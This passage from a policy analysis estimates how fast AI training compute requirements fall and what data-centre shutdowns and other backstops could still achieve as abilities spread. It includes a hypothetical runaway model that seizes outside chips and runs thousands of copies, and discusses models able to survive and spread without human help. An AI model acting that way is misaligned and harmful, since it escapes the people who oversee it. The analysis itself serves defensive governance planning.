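Even if every developer kept its weights secret, other people could eventually train an equivalent model with fewer chips. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, which reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves differ enormously.

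- **About 3 times a year.** Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year.
- **About 6 times a year.** *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind Epoch AI's combined score, used results from many benchmarks. The estimate depends on figures for training compute that developers often don't disclose.
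- **16 to 60 times a year.** Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of ability. He described this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

In Epoch AI's data on individual models, the rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls depends greatly on which models are compared. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher with 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many. This implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of a little under 3 a year, or more if one allows for the higher score. Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months after xAI's Grok 4, scored slightly higher than Grok 4, apparently with only about 1/86 of the compute. But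 Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed.

The very high estimates measure how easily followers can catch up, which matters more for the spread of dangerous abilities. But catching up is easier than leading, because a follower knows what is possible and can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. American companies complain that Chinese developers distil their models. If they are right, shutting down the leading closed models would also slow the open ones behind them.

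### An illustration: from 100,000 chips to a few hundred

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year. With the same type of chip and the same training time:

*chips needed after t years = 100,000 ÷ rᵗ*

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
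| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 33,000 | 3,700 | 410 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 17,000 | 460 | 13 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 6,300 | 24 | Less than one | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1,700 | Less than one | Less than one | 1.1 years |

The last column uses 1,000 chips because MIRI's researchers were unsure whether governments could find a secret cluster of that size.

Small differences in the rate lead to very large differences in the number of chips over five years. The confidence interval around the lowest estimate alone gives anything from 24 to 5,100 chips. The results of less than one chip probably mean that such fast rates can't last, since the rates come from about two years of data and the easy improvements will run out. But the example also ignores improvements in the chips themselves, which would reduce the numbers further.

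Running the finished model would take even fewer chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips trailed the best models by a year or less. That lag is much shorter than the five years Buterin allowed for.

### What a shutdown could still remove

Large data centres still matter, because an owner of 100,000 chips can use the same better methods to train a stronger model than an owner of 400 can. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. If only the most capable systems are dangerous, and they continue to need the largest sites, governments will still have a small number of buildings to watch.

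Total compute also limits how many copies can run at once. Suppose each copy of a runaway model needs the equivalent of 20 H100s. On a developer's million H100s, the system could run 50,000 copies. If it had also taken over 2,000 H100s elsewhere, it could run 100 more. Shutting down the developer's sites would remove 99.8% of the copies. The remaining 100 would need about 500 days to do what the full number could do in one, assuming the work divided evenly. (One copy can serve many agents at a time, but that doesn't change the proportions.)

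That would help a lot against a system whose task takes a lot of labour, such as designing its successor or attacking thousands of organisations. It would help less if one copy could do the harm by itself. Even then, the surviving copies could make fewer attempts, and people would have time to look for them.

A shutdown could also reach many copies of open models. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so anyone running an open model on a large scale will often have to rent chips from one of them. In an emergency, those companies could refuse to run a particular model, but they would have to work out which customers were using it. A customer who had modified or renamed the model would be harder to identify.

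This argument weakens as models get cheaper to run. AISI's attempts at the simulated company network cost roughly $85 each with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### How long each backstop has

As an ability spreads, each kind of backstop loses its effect in a different way.

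| Backstop | While the ability needs large sites and secret weights | Once people can download it or train it cheaply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order to the developer | Can stop every authorised copy | Stops only the developer's own service |
| Closing a building or cutting its power | Can end a training run or remove a large share of the copies | Removes one host among many |
| Chips with expiring licences | Can stop most large-scale use if the scheme covers most chips | Misses the older and consumer chips that are now good enough |
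| Treaty limits enforced by airstrikes | Inspectors have a few large sites to find | Limits must fall until they cover ordinary computers, and there may be no target worth striking |
| Sabotage of a rival's project | The rival has a few conspicuous sites | Delaying the largest project leaves many smaller ones |
| Restricting the internet | Can keep the weights from leaving | Barely affects copies that each run on one server |

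How long the first situation lasts depends on whether anyone publishes the weights. If open developers keep releasing models at the present rate, they will match a new ability roughly four to seven months after closed developers release it, and it may run on consumer hardware within about another year. If nobody publishes, the illustration suggests that training the model will need a conspicuous site for between one and four years. The four-year figure uses the slowest estimate of efficiency gains, which is also the best established.

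Each new level of ability starts the period again, so the strongest models could remain in a few large sites for much longer. Being able to shut down those sites is enough if the danger always comes from the strongest models, because defenders would then have better systems than anyone running an old one. But if some fixed level of ability, such as being able to survive and spread without human help, is dangerous however much stronger the newest models are, a government has only months after the first model reaches that level to use a data centre shutdown, going by AISI's figures.
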